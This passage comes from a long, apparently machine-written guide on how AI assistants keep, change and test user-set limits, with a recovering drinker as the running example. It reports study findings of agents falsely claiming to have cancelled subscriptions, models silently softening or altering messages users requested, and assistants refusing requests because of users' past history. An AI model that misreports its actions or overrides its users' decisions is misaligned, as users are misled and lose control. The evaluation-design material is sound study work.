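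Agents also misreported failures. Across both obstructed versions, 440 attempts ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of them the agent told the user that it had cancelled the subscription. The smallest model made 108 of these false reports. The user would keep paying without knowing, so software should check the agent's report against the account's status. Likewise, if an assistant claims to have removed a wine bar from a shared itinerary, the software should check the itinerary.

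The test left out the strongest commercial models and ran most models without extended reasoning, so current products may do better. The pressure it applied came from sellers, not from other users' tastes.

### What strict enforcement costs

Strict checks sometimes block things the user wants. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 suggestions break the limit, and a checker catches 95% of them but also blocks 3% of the permitted ones. It will block 19 violations and about 29 permitted suggestions, so about 60% of the suggestions it blocks should have been allowed.

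Classifiers sometimes miss a label, which can let an action past a "never" rule, or add an extra one, which can block something harmless. In the study of user-written rules, a language model sorted 100 unfamiliar tools by what they could do. It matched people's main label for 90% of the tools but their full set of labels for only 69%, on a test that deliberately included ambiguous tools.

Developers can reduce overblocking by narrowing a filter rule, but the narrower rule may allow content the user wanted blocked. *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes software that turns plain-language complaints into filter rules. Its language model prompt rejects "Block anime" as too broad and recommends blocking only anime posts with obvious sexual or vulgar content. That suits a user who was complaining about vulgar posts, but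 it overrides one who meant all anime. The same approach could turn "Never suggest bars" into "Never suggest rowdy bars".

Asking the user about every doubtful case avoids some errors but burdens them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends batching low-risk actions, pausing before the first consequential change, and showing its exact effect and the remaining alternatives. That works for payments and deletions, but if a checker can't determine whether a venue is a bar, the assistant should usually pick another venue instead of asking.

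A boundary can also conflict with safety. A filter that removes every mention of alcohol would delete the warning that a dessert contains rum, which this user especially needs. If the user writes that they stopped drinking suddenly and are shaking and confused, the assistant should tell them that alcohol withdrawal can be dangerous and that they need medical help, but the filter would block that message too. Neither message breaks the recorded limit, because neither suggests a drink. Some boundaries conflict with safety more directly, such as a rule never to mention the user's health. Developers should decide in advance which emergencies justify an exception and tell users about these exceptions when they set the limit.

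### When other people are involved

A user's boundary doesn't give the assistant authority over other people. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out, access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel someone else's meeting. If a colleague schedules a farewell party at a wine bar, the assistant can avoid recommending it, but it shouldn't delete the event. Hiding the invitation would also be wrong unless the user asked for it, because the user may want to reply or suggest another place.

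Group plans raise a harder problem. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that no rule for combining people's preferences can, whatever those preferences are, both follow every unanimous preference and give at least two people the final say over some personal matter. In his example, a prude wants nobody to read a certain novel, but would rather read it than let another person read it. The other person wants to read it, but would prefer that the prude read it. If each controls their own reading, the prude refuses and the other person reads it, although both would have preferred the prude to read it.

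The conflict arises because each person cares about what the others do, as friends planning an evening usually do. Everyone in the group, including the user in recovery, might rank the rooftop bar above the night market because they want to spend the evening together. An assistant that always follows unanimous preferences would then suggest the bar, despite the user's limit. A developer has to decide whether the boundary or the unanimous preference takes priority, and a boundary is only useful if it takes priority. The user can still waive it for an evening by asking for the bar, but the assistant shouldn't waive it for them because it predicts that everyone would be happier.

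## Letting users change or withdraw a boundary

Suppose a second user typed "never suggest bars or drinks" while she was pregnant. A year later, she asks for a wine bar for her birthday, and the assistant reminds her that she avoids alcohol. It has followed her boundary reliably, but the boundary now gets in her way. Because the boundary record doesn't store a reason, the assistant can't distinguish her from the user in recovery, so the rules for changing a boundary have to work for both.

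### What counts as a change

| Change | What the user has to do | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten | State the stricter limit | Immediately |
| Suspend | Ask directly for something the limit covers | For that request only |
| Loosen or delete | Say that the limit itself has changed | Immediately, unless the user chose a delay in advance |

Only the user can change or withdraw a boundary, not the company or a friend in a group chat. If the user mentions a bad day, the assistant may be more careful for the evening, but it should ask before making the boundary stricter permanently.

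A user who has told an assistant not to suggest bars might later write "Find me a wine bar for Friday", which lifts the limit only for Friday, or "you can suggest bars again", which ends it. If the user writes only "bars are fine", the assistant can apply that to the current plan and ask whether to remove the limit altogether.

Behaviour alone shouldn't change a limit because it doesn't reveal what the user intends, as with the refused topics that returned on TikTok. A bar receipt might come from a colleague's farewell party or from a relapse. Wrongly keeping a limit is usually safer than wrongly removing it, since a user who no longer wants the limit can say so in one sentence.

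Repeated exceptions are harder to interpret. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, studied HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on sites like Facebook by adding obstacles, such as a timer or a tab that closes itself. It asks users how strong the obstacle should be. Among 1,240 people who had answered at least 200 times, most wanted some obstacle at first, but 73% chose none the 200th time. In a later study, the most common answer was to have no obstacle on this visit and be asked again on the next.

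Software that learned from these choices would treat most people as having given up their goal. Their wish to be asked again suggests that many had not, although Kovacs and colleagues note that some may only have found the question useful. An assistant should therefore leave the limit in place even after a user makes ten exceptions in a row.

### When an assistant follows the user's past

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses "relational schema lock-in" to describe an assistant letting its accumulated picture of a user override their current instruction without their authorization. Such an assistant relies too heavily on who the user used to be, unlike a sycophantic one, which gives too much weight to what the user says now.

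Yang gathered 118 public reports of assistants that drew on past exchanges or otherwise interfered with what users wanted. In one, a user asked for a final image prompt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. Another assistant cited a remark about poor sleep when it declined an unrelated technical task. When users decided that their characters would leave, some role-playing apps wrote that the characters had stayed. Such reports can't show how common the problem is, and outsiders can't be sure that the past exchanges caused the behaviour.

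An experiment with six models gives better evidence about the cause. Each model spent ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the earlier conversation, such as an offer to reinstate Alex when the executive had defended the removal throughout. In a second test, a founder who had been planning to take a company public decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board.

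| Model | Wrote the message about Alex (of 45) | Wrote the founder's actual decision (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.4 | 45 | 0 |

When Yang gave five of the models the requests about Alex with no earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance, at least for those five. But in 49 of the 73 cases where a model didn't write the message, it questioned or postponed the decision rather than refusing outright. The executive had reversed a major decision without giving a reason, and a human assistant might also have asked about it.

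Changing a message without telling the user is harder to defend. Of the 197 messages about Alex that the models wrote, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. In the founder's case, 36 of the 90 replies were emails that announced a pause or a delay instead of the decision to stay private. A test that checks only whether the assistant produced an email would count those emails as successes.

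Yang then tested how people respond, using scripted replies instead of a live model. In an imaginary scenario, 360 people worked with an assistant on a letter supporting an investment in a startup. After another investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw their money and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the difference. Of these 60, 45 (75.0%) sent the suspension letter, seven sent a cancellation letter and eight sent nothing. This group rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than one that simply complied.

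Of the 45, 34 said afterward that they wanted a suspension and 11 said they still wanted to cancel, so the 75.0% doesn't mean that three-quarters of people sent a letter they disagreed with. The 34 may have changed their minds before sending the letter or accepted its wording afterward. Even when the assistant complied, 43.3% of participants ended up wanting a suspension, so many were not firmly committed to cancelling. The 11 are clearer evidence of harm, although Yang asked what they wanted only after they had sent the letter and can't say whether they had noticed the change.

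Fewer people sent a letter when the assistant asked, before writing anything, whether they wanted its opinion (60.7%) than when it complied immediately (88.3%). All the letters sent after the question were faithful to the original request. An assistant should therefore save such questions for decisions with serious consequences. When the second user asks for a wine bar for her birthday, it should find one. Booking a tea room and calling it "the place you asked for" would be worse than openly refusing, because she might not notice until she arrived.

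In one of Yang's reports, a programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class (a self-contained unit of code), the assistant refused, and the programmer celebrated. Yang doesn't count this as lock-in because the programmer had authorized the assistant to keep the rule.

That rule would have been pointless if it had not applied to the programmer's own later requests. "Never suggest bars or drinks" is different because it limits what the assistant brings up, so the assistant can still answer a direct question about bars. The user has to say so if they want the limit to cover their own requests too.

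### When users ask to be held to a limit

Suppose the user in recovery adds, "Don't help me find a drink at night, even if I ask." This is precommitment, which *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* describes as setting up a barrier now against acting differently later. If the user then asks for the nearest bar at eleven one night, the assistant has two conflicting instructions from the same person.

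Psychiatry offers the best argument for keeping a user's earlier boundary when they later try to withdraw it. Some people with episodic mental illness write self-binding directives, consenting in advance to treatment they expect to refuse during a crisis. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that Dutch law has provided for these since 2008. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed explanations from 565 people with bipolar disorder, of whom 463 (82%) supported the idea. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon," and 89% of the supporters said that illness distorts their thinking.

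Many of them knew this from experience, since 62% of the 565 respondents had been in hospital for their mental health. If they are right, following the present instruction favours a state of mind that the person has already judged unreliable. The response rate was only 5.61%, so the survey can't show what most people with bipolar disorder think. Among the 65 respondents who rejected such directives, 40% said their thinking when unwell was still valid.

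In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) argue for following a person's present instruction over an earlier one. A Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, is named after the hero who had himself tied to a mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. They argue that forcing treatment on someone who can make their own decisions is paternalism, even if that person asked for it earlier. They would allow force only if there is good reason to believe the person has lost the ability to decide and the treatment will help.

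They take no position on other diagnoses but note that people with substance use disorder are generally considered competent. A craving at eleven at night therefore doesn't automatically invalidate a request. In psychiatry, a clinician can examine the patient, and *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a member of the treatment team signs the directive along with the patient. The assistant sees only a few typed words and can't judge whether someone is competent.

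Without the added sentence, the assistant should follow the user's present request, and refusing it would lock the user into the earlier boundary. The assistant can name a nearby bar, but it shouldn't propose another one the next evening.

With the added sentence, the assistant should refuse for the night. Lundahl and colleagues object to detention, physical restraint and forced medication, whereas this user can still find a bar on a map in a minute. The refusal therefore gives them little protection beyond a pause, which is what they asked for. The assistant should state once that it is following their own rule, explain how to change it, and keep helping with everything else. If the user needs the bar's address to collect a drunk friend, the assistant should provide it, because the rule is about finding a drink. The user could be lying, but they could also look up the address themselves.

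A user should be able to cancel the rule altogether after a delay they chose in advance, such as waiting until noon the next day. The delay protects them through the night they were worried about, and they can still cancel at noon if they want to. A rule they could never cancel would give their earlier decision permanent control, which is hard to justify when nobody can check whether the later decision is sound.

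### What stays in memory after a change

Changing the record doesn't necessarily change everything the assistant remembers. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on simulated conversations in which users changed or withdrew information. Its score deducts points when an answer relies on outdated information. The average deduction, out of a possible 300 points, rose from 18.2 for a week of conversations to 29.5 for three months. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations that the researchers examined by hand. In one case, the system recommended a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

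The test covered preferences, activities and goals, but outdated boundaries could also make the model too strict or too lenient. The second user's old limit might keep blocking wine bars after she has removed it. If the user in recovery tightens "no bars" to "no bars or restaurants with wine lists", an older note might lead the model to recommend those restaurants again. This is another reason to show the model only the current version of a limit.

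Forgetting is harder than updating, because other messages can reveal what the user deleted. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long fictional conversations, along with ordinary messages that implied each secret. They then deleted the messages that stated the secrets. Assistants with the simplest memory design, which stores every message word for word, could still answer 57–60% of questions about the secrets. The same models answered 96–99% when the researchers gave them all the surviving clues directly.

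Having a model choose ten more messages to delete for each secret reduced these figures to 8–11% and 41–46%. An assistant can appear to have forgotten something that its memory still reveals. Across all five memory designs, models given the clues that survived this cleanup could still recover 39–76% of the secrets. The main problem was that the software considered only twenty messages for deletion and often missed the important ones. In a smaller test, considering sixty but still deleting only ten lowered recovery by 12.5–23.9 percentage points. The researchers designed the clues, so the results don't show how often real conversations contain them.

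For the user in recovery, the clues might be a weekly meeting in the calendar, orders of alcohol-free beer, and a message about a sober anniversary. Deleting "never suggest bars or drinks" leaves all of these in place. The software should therefore offer two commands, one to stop applying a limit and one to forget the subject. Someone who only wants to lift a limit may want the software to record that they lifted it, so that a model doesn't infer it again from old beer orders. If they want the subject forgotten, the software should delete that record too.

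Users may not want an AI companion to bring up what it remembers about them, even when the memory is accurate. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) describes how eight users experienced their AI companions' use of memory. One said the companion kept returning to a painful experience that the user was trying to move on from. When the same user asked for an iced drink to cool down, the companion repeated an old reminder to avoid cold things. Another user wanted the companion to forget a temporary mood, or to remember it for a week at most.

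Guo, He and Quan wrote a prompt that has the model check each memory before using it. The model checks whether the memory is still true, whether the user permits its use, whether it adds anything, why it is relevant now, and how much can be inferred from it. It then ignores the memory, uses it silently, mentions it, or asks the user first. In one test, a user wanted to celebrate after an exam. Without the checks, the model suggested putting the user's earlier sleeplessness and fear of failure aside, which brought both back into the conversation. With them, it congratulated the user and suggested a meal, a film or a walk.

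Two AI judges compared 400 pairs of replies and preferred those written with the checks by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The gain was unclear for the GPT and Claude models, and no users judged the replies. The full history also stays in the prompt, so the model can still mention something it should have ignored. Still, the exam example suggests that once the second user has lifted her limit, the assistant should recommend wine bars without remarking that she used to avoid them.

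### Delays, expiry dates and reviews

Online gambling has the clearest rules for changing a personal limit. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* sets out the British rules that apply from 30 September 2026. Gambling companies must lower a customer's limit immediately on request. To raise one, the customer must ask, wait at least 24 hours and then confirm. Making a limit easier to tighten than to loosen is called asymmetric friction. Companies must also prompt active customers to review their account at least every six months.

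The evidence for such limits is weaker than the rules might suggest. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) wrote in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* that there was no clear evidence that voluntary limits stop people spending more than they planned. A 2024 review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, describes a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which heavy players who set a limit cut their spending more than players who didn't. But only 1.31% of gamblers set one, and they may already have wanted to cut back. Neither finding isolates the effect of the 24-hour wait.

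| Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before loosening | None of the delay alone in the gambling studies above | Unknown |
| Exceptions at any time | 46 YouTube users over three weeks | Users felt more in control than with recommendations always on |
| Occasional questions about strictness | 1,108 HabitLab users, assigned at random | Fewer left than when asked on every visit |
| No access without a commitment | A study platform, without random assignment | More regular study, according to its authors |
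| Expiry date | None in the studies above | Unknown |
| Review every six months | None in the studies above | Unknown |

The YouTube test concerns the second user's problem, a limit that sometimes gets in the way. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) note that people easily get around weak limits and often abandon tools with strong ones. Their app let people turn recommendations on and off at any time. Participants switched a median of 8.5 times in a week, often searching for a particular video first and turning recommendations on afterward. They rated their sense of control at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 when recommendations were always on and 5.0 when the app opened with a search box. The difference between 5.4 and 5.0 was not statistically significant, and everyone tried the switchable version last, so familiarity may have raised its rating.

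*Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) supports stricter enforcement. The platform it studied admitted students only if they had a current booking, and the paper attributes the scheme's success to this rule, since an earlier reminder scheme had failed. But the two schemes ran in different settings. Also, a student locked out of a lesson can book another, while a user who can't get help from an assistant may switch to a different assistant.

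In the HabitLab experiment, people asked about strictness on a quarter of their visits were 22% less likely to stop using the software at any given time than people asked on every visit. Those who were never asked fell in between, with no reliable difference from the every-visit group. The experiment didn't measure whether people kept to their limits. If the limit is on alcohol, each question also reminds the user of drinking and gives them another chance to give in.

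A gentler review would show users all their limits together on a settings page every six months, without singling out alcohol or asking whether they still mean it. If a user didn't respond, every limit would stay in place except those that had reached an end date the user set.

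## Testing boundary persistence before release

An assistant can follow the instruction "never suggest bars or drinks" all afternoon, then stop following it a week later when its software rewrites the user's memory summary. A single question right after the user sets the limit can't reveal this failure, so a developer has to test boundary persistence, meaning how reliably the assistant follows a limit across turns, sessions, topics and model updates until the user changes it.

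### Building the conversations

In each trial, a simulated user sets one limit, talks about other things, and later gives the assistant an opportunity to break it. The developer varies the limit, the conversation in between, and the opportunity.

| Part | What to vary | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | What it restricts | "Never suggest bars or drinks", "don't bring up my ex", "never pay a deposit" |
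| Wording | Direct, polite, joking, or tucked into another request | "Three days in Lisbon, please, and no booze in any plan you ever make me" |
| Delay | How long ago the user set the limit | Minutes, a day, a week, a month |
| Unrelated talk | How much comes in between | None, or enough to force a rewrite of the memory |
| Occasion | How strongly the request invites a violation | "Plan my Saturday", then "can you make it livelier?" |
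| Route | How the assistant could break the limit | An itinerary, a booking, a notification |

Four options for each part would give 4,096 combinations, so the developer should draw combinations at random instead of trying them all.

Developers can simulate a month's delay in a test instead of waiting a month. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, stores each test user's history in databases and lets the assistant see only events before a chosen date. Developers can backdate conversations in the same way, but the memory software must process them as it would in real use, because that step is the most likely to lose the user's boundary.

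The unrelated filler turns in a test must not hint at the user's limit. Zhu and Yuan kept the word overlap between their filler turns and the rule below 5%, and had five people check that a sample of the dialogues sounded natural. Later turns in their dialogues also made the rule harder to follow. For example, after a user asked for exactly three bullet points, the next questions called for long explanations.

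A test request is useful only if the assistant is likely to break the user's limit when it hasn't been told about it. *SEQUOR* ran models without each rule and kept the rule only if at least 70% of the answers broke it. A developer can similarly run each request without the limit and measure how often the assistant suggests a drink. If it never suggests one when planning a trip to the dentist, the same result with the limit in place doesn't show that it follows the limit. Requests chosen this way show how the assistant behaves when it is likely to break the limit, so the developer should also run a set of ordinary requests and report the two sets of results separately.

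The whole test has to be run again whenever the model or the memory software changes. A newer model can lose a behaviour that an older one had. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 models on six behaviours, one of which was declining to act as a user's partner or personal adviser. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on that behaviour, and the Claude 4 models that followed scored 12–24%.

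To compare versions fairly, the developer should use the same scoring rules and judge for each. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, recommends this in *Best Practice* (2026) and also suggests keeping test questions private, because a model can score higher on material it has seen in training. The guide covers tests of what models can do, not how they tend to behave, but its advice applies equally well here.

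### What to count

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Overrides divided by opportunities |
| Time to first override | Opportunities and days before a user's first override |
| Repeated requests after refusal | Times the assistant asks the user to reconsider, per 100 opportunities |
| Overblocking | Permitted requests that the assistant refuses or waters down because of the limit, divided by all permitted requests |
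| Burden | Unnecessary questions and repeated corrections per task |

An average time to first override would exclude the many users who finish the test without an override, so it would describe only the failures. A better measure is the share of users who have seen no override after one, five and twenty opportunities.

The developer needs separate requests to test for overblocking, because an assistant that refuses to plan evenings would pass a test that only checks whether it suggests a bar. The user in recovery could, for example, ask for a restaurant that happens to serve wine, a gift for a colleague who collects whisky, and a wine bar. The developer should also have some users withdraw their limits and check that the assistant stops applying them.

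Measuring only one kind of failure can mislead developers. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a memory system stricter about which notes it passed to the model. Failures caused by irrelevant notes fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use relevant ones rose from 20% to 97%.

The developer should count corrections such as "I told you, no bars", as well as the unnecessary questions that Liu's booking benchmark counted. Each correction means that the user had to enforce a boundary the assistant should have remembered.

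An average override rate can hide the users an assistant serves worst. Suppose 300 simulated users have 20 opportunities each and the override rate is 1%. Every user may face the same small risk, or three users may have their limits overridden every time. The developer should therefore break the results down by kind of limit, wording and delay, and look at the users with the most overrides. Some of them will have been unlucky. Even if everyone faced the same 1% risk at each opportunity, about five of the 300 would see two or more overrides, so the developer should retest the worst-served users with new conversations before drawing conclusions about them.

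### Separating other users' influence from forgetting

A mirrored test helps show whether the assistant overrode a user's limit because of other users' tastes or because it failed to retain the limit. One simulated user rules out an option that most users choose, and another uses the same words to rule out one that few choose. Both then ask for the same kind of evening. The developer also runs the conversations without any limit to measure how often the assistant suggests each option by default. The numbers below are invented.

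| Limit | Suggestions in 1,000 runs without the limit | Suggestions in 1,000 runs with it | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never suggest bars" (opposes the popular choice) | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| "Never suggest tea houses" (agrees with it) | 200 | 10 | 5% |

The assistant broke the limit on bars four times as often, but this doesn't show that popularity weakened the limit, because an assistant that forgot every kind of limit in 5% of conversations would produce the same numbers. If the assistant had suggested bars 80 times instead of 40, the limit would have failed at twice the rate for the popular option as for the unpopular one, and other users' influence would be a likely explanation. The user in recovery is worse off either way, because popular options come up more often.

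Bars and tea houses differ in more than popularity, and developers may have trained the model to be careful about alcohol. If the system uses a popularity signal, such as the number of bookings or a score based on similar users, the developer should vary only that signal and keep the venues, descriptions and limit the same. If overrides increase when the forbidden venue has more bookings, the signal is causing the increase.

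Swapping booking numbers doesn't affect preferences the model learned during training. To test those, a developer would have to train two versions of the model on comparisons in which the majority favors opposite responses, which is affordable mainly for small models.

For each override, the developer should record whether the forbidden item was more popular than the permitted alternatives, and report these population-directed errors separately from other failures, such as an unauthorized payment. The mirrored and swapped runs help identify the cause of these errors, since the count shows only their direction.

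To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between override rates of 4% and 1%, a developer needs roughly 420 conversations in each group. Detecting a difference between 2% and 1% takes about 2,300 in each group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a function for this calculation.

The "Avoid Value Manipulation" section of *HumanAgencyBench* comes closest, among published tests, to testing population influence. In each of its 500 messages, a user with an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, must choose between that value and a conventional benefit such as money. Models lose points for steering the user toward the benefit. The average score was 42.1%, with Meta's models at 56.2% and Anthropic's at 25.1%.

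This suggests that many models push users toward what most people would want. But Sturgeon and colleagues did not include mirrored cases, so some models may instead question any choice with a significant downside. They also picked odd values to avoid triggering the models' safety training, so those values are a poor substitute for sobriety.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a developer runs 299 independent trials and finds no overrides. If the true override rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

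0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%

This is just under 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. In general, n trials without an override support a rate below about 3/n at that confidence level. A larger test can allow for a few overrides.

| Overrides found | Trials needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The developer must choose the row before the test starts. Adding trials after each failure until the assistant passes gives a bad assistant several chances. The smallest test, which requires 299 trials without an override, can also fail a good assistant. One with a true override rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would pass only 22% of the time.

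A rate below 1% may still be too high for the user. At 0.5%, the chance of at least one override in 200 opportunities is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a system violates a user's boundary in 0.1% of interactions, it has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 200 independent interactions. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 independent trials without a violation. Automation makes that many trials feasible, and they are worth running to test a limit on alcohol.

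The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work when a test finds no overrides. It multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate, so the margin is zero, as if the test had proved that the assistant never overrides a boundary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against this type of interval when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but turns within one conversation are not, because they share the same wording, stored record and earlier answers. A memory rewrite that drops the limit at turn 12 puts every later turn at risk, and if the assistant mentions the limit at turn 3, the next few turns are probably safe.

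*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a standard correction for such groups. The developer divides the number of observations by

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of observations per group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take 30 conversations with ten opportunities each and no overrides. If ρ is 0.3, the 300 opportunities are worth about 81 independent ones and support only a rate below 3.6%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

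The correction can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the uncertainty on a reading test with several questions per passage was three times what the simple formula gave.

If a test finds no overrides, the developer can't use it to estimate ρ, the correlation between answers to the same user, so it is safest to count users instead of turns. If 299 independent users have ten opportunities each and none sees an override, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such users would see any override in ten opportunities. This is a stronger claim than saying that fewer than 1% of single answers would contain an override. But if all 299 users ruled out bars, the developer can't conclude anything about boundaries on gambling or an ex-partner.

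Repeating a conversation doesn't add a new user, but it does reduce the noise in that conversation's result. In Miller's worked example, though, even unlimited repeats remove only two-thirds of the variance. To compare two versions of an assistant, the developer should run both on the same conversations and analyse the difference in results for each conversation. In another of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance by a third without extra runs.

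### Checking the simulated users and the judge

A language model can play the user during the unrelated talk, but the developer should script the limit and the request that might lead the model being tested to break it. Otherwise the simulated user may repeat the limit by accident, or ask one version an easier question than another. Simulated users may also state limits more clearly than people do, which a small trial with volunteers can reveal. The volunteers should use harmless limits such as "never suggest sushi", and the trial should not recruit people in recovery to test limits on alcohol.

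A second model usually judges the answers, and its mistakes matter more when overrides are rare. *SEQUOR* tested possible judges by having models write some answers that followed a rule and others that broke it. The chosen judge caught 98.8% of the violations but wrongly flagged 11.5% of the compliant answers. If 5 of 1,000 answers contain an override, a judge with these error rates will flag about 119 answers, only 5 of which will be real overrides. The apparent override rate would be 12% instead of 0.5%, so a person has to read every flagged answer.

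Missed overrides are harder to find, because a random sample of unflagged answers will rarely contain one. The developer can plant 100 known overrides among the answers, including subtle ones such as "a nightcap with a view", and count how many the judge catches. If it catches 90, the developer needs 332 trials with no flagged overrides, instead of 299, to support an override rate below 1%. *SEQUOR*'s models broke the rules on purpose, so their violations were probably easier to spot than a real assistant's.

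Failure rates can also depend heavily on the judge, as they did in Kruthof's DriftBench. A requirement such as "at most one override" is therefore meaningful only if the judge is fixed and a person confirms what it flags.

Human raters also disagree with one another. For *HumanAgencyBench*, 468 people rated 900 answers, and an individual's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The main AI judge agreed more closely with the average person, at 0.58. But those raters were judging support for human agency, which is a vague quality. Whether an answer recommends a wine list is a more concrete question, and the boundary record described earlier already settles it. One person could read all 299 answers in about ten hours, at two minutes each, so the developer wouldn't need an AI judge.

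### What published tests cover

No published test described here measures how often, over months, an assistant does something a user told it never to do. *PersonaMem-v3* comes closest. Its simulated users tell an AI in their social media feed to show more or less of a topic, and the benchmark checks the feed after 24 hours, 72 hours and seven days. The eight systems that Jiang and colleagues tested, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 72.6 and 77.5 out of 100.

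These scores measure how well a system ranks the posts, and they combine requests for more of a topic with requests for less, so a score of 77.5 doesn't mean the system broke 22.5% of refusals. In a separate task, where personal details would be unwelcome or the user had told the assistant not to use them, scores ranged from 59.7 to 83.4.

The benchmark's 200 users are based on real activity on Meta's platforms, but Meta pooled the histories of about ten people with similar interests and then drew new users from each pool. This protects privacy, but it probably also loses the unusual users that a test of population influence needs most.

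*PersistBench* tests for the opposite mistake, in which a model uses a memory it should have ignored. The typical model among the 18 tested used a note about one part of the user's life when answering an unrelated question in 53% of cases. In about 97% of another set of cases, it let a stored belief influence an answer that should have been objective.

Those rates are high partly because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. If each answer failed independently 22% of the time, about 53% of cases would fail. The benchmark is most useful as a template for overblocking tests, because it shows that ignoring irrelevant memories and using helpful ones are separate skills. GPT-5.2 let irrelevant memories affect its answers in only 4% of cases but failed to use helpful ones properly in 23%. For Claude Opus 4.5,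 the figures were 18% and 2%. Newer models have since replaced both.

*HumanAgencyBench* can't measure boundary persistence because each test is a single message. Its "Maintain Social Boundaries" category covers the limits of the assistant's own role, not limits that a user sets.

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested for manipulation directly in an older benchmark, *DarkBench*. They gave 14 models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, and found it in 48% of the answers. The rate for "user retention" was 77%, but that category covers chatbots that pose as the user's friend. Kran and colleagues mention that nagging could appear in apps that send notifications, but they don't test for it. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant keeps asking after a refusal will have to write those tests.

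### A sample result and decision

The results below are invented. The developer ran the test with 600 simulated users, 100 for each of six kinds of limit. Each user's limit had five opportunities to be overridden over a simulated month. The developer used a separate set of conversations to test the effect of booking numbers. People confirmed every override that the judge flagged, and the judge caught 97 of 100 planted overrides.

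| Measure | Requirement set in advance | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who saw an override | At most 1 of 600 | 4 of 600 | No |
| Worst kind of limit | At most 1 of 100 users | Alcohol, 4 of 100 | No |
| Override rate | None | 7 of 3,000 opportunities (0.23%) | n/a |
| Time to first override | None | Fourth or fifth opportunity for all four users | n/a |
| Repeated requests after refusal | At most 1 per 100 opportunities | 0.4 | Yes |
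| Overblocking | At most 5% of permitted requests | 21 of 600 (3.5%) | Yes |
| Burden | At most 0.2 questions or corrections per task | 0.11 | Yes |
| Effect of booking numbers | No significant difference | 5 of 420 overrides when bars were popular, 4 of 420 when they were not | Yes |

This version should not be released. Four of the 600 users (0.67%) saw an override, and the true share could be as high as 1.5%, even though a press release could truthfully say that the version respected users' limits 99.8% of the time.

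The pattern of failures is more worrying than their number. All four users whose limits were overridden had ruled out alcohol. If the six kinds of limit were equally at risk, four failures would all involve the same kind in only about one in 200 tests. None of these users saw an override before the fourth opportunity. If the software rewrote its memory summaries just before then, the developer should check whether the saved prompts still included the limit. Good scores for burden and overblocking don't make up for these failures, because being asked fewer questions doesn't compensate a user for a broken limit.

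The booking numbers made no visible difference, but a test of this size would probably miss any effect smaller than the gap between 4% and 1%. The developer can therefore rule out only a large effect.

After fixing the memory software, the developer should run the full test on 600 new users, because a fix can work on the conversations that exposed the fault and fail on others. The assistant passes if it overrides the stated boundaries of at most one of these users and still meets the other requirements.

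## Auditing a service that is already in use

An assistant that passes every test before release can still break users' limits afterward. Real users state limits in ways the tests didn't include, the company runs experiments on some users, and new venues and advertisers keep arriving. An audit of the live service should find out how often the assistant overrides a limit, and why. How much an auditor can learn depends mainly on what they are allowed to see.

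### What each auditor can establish

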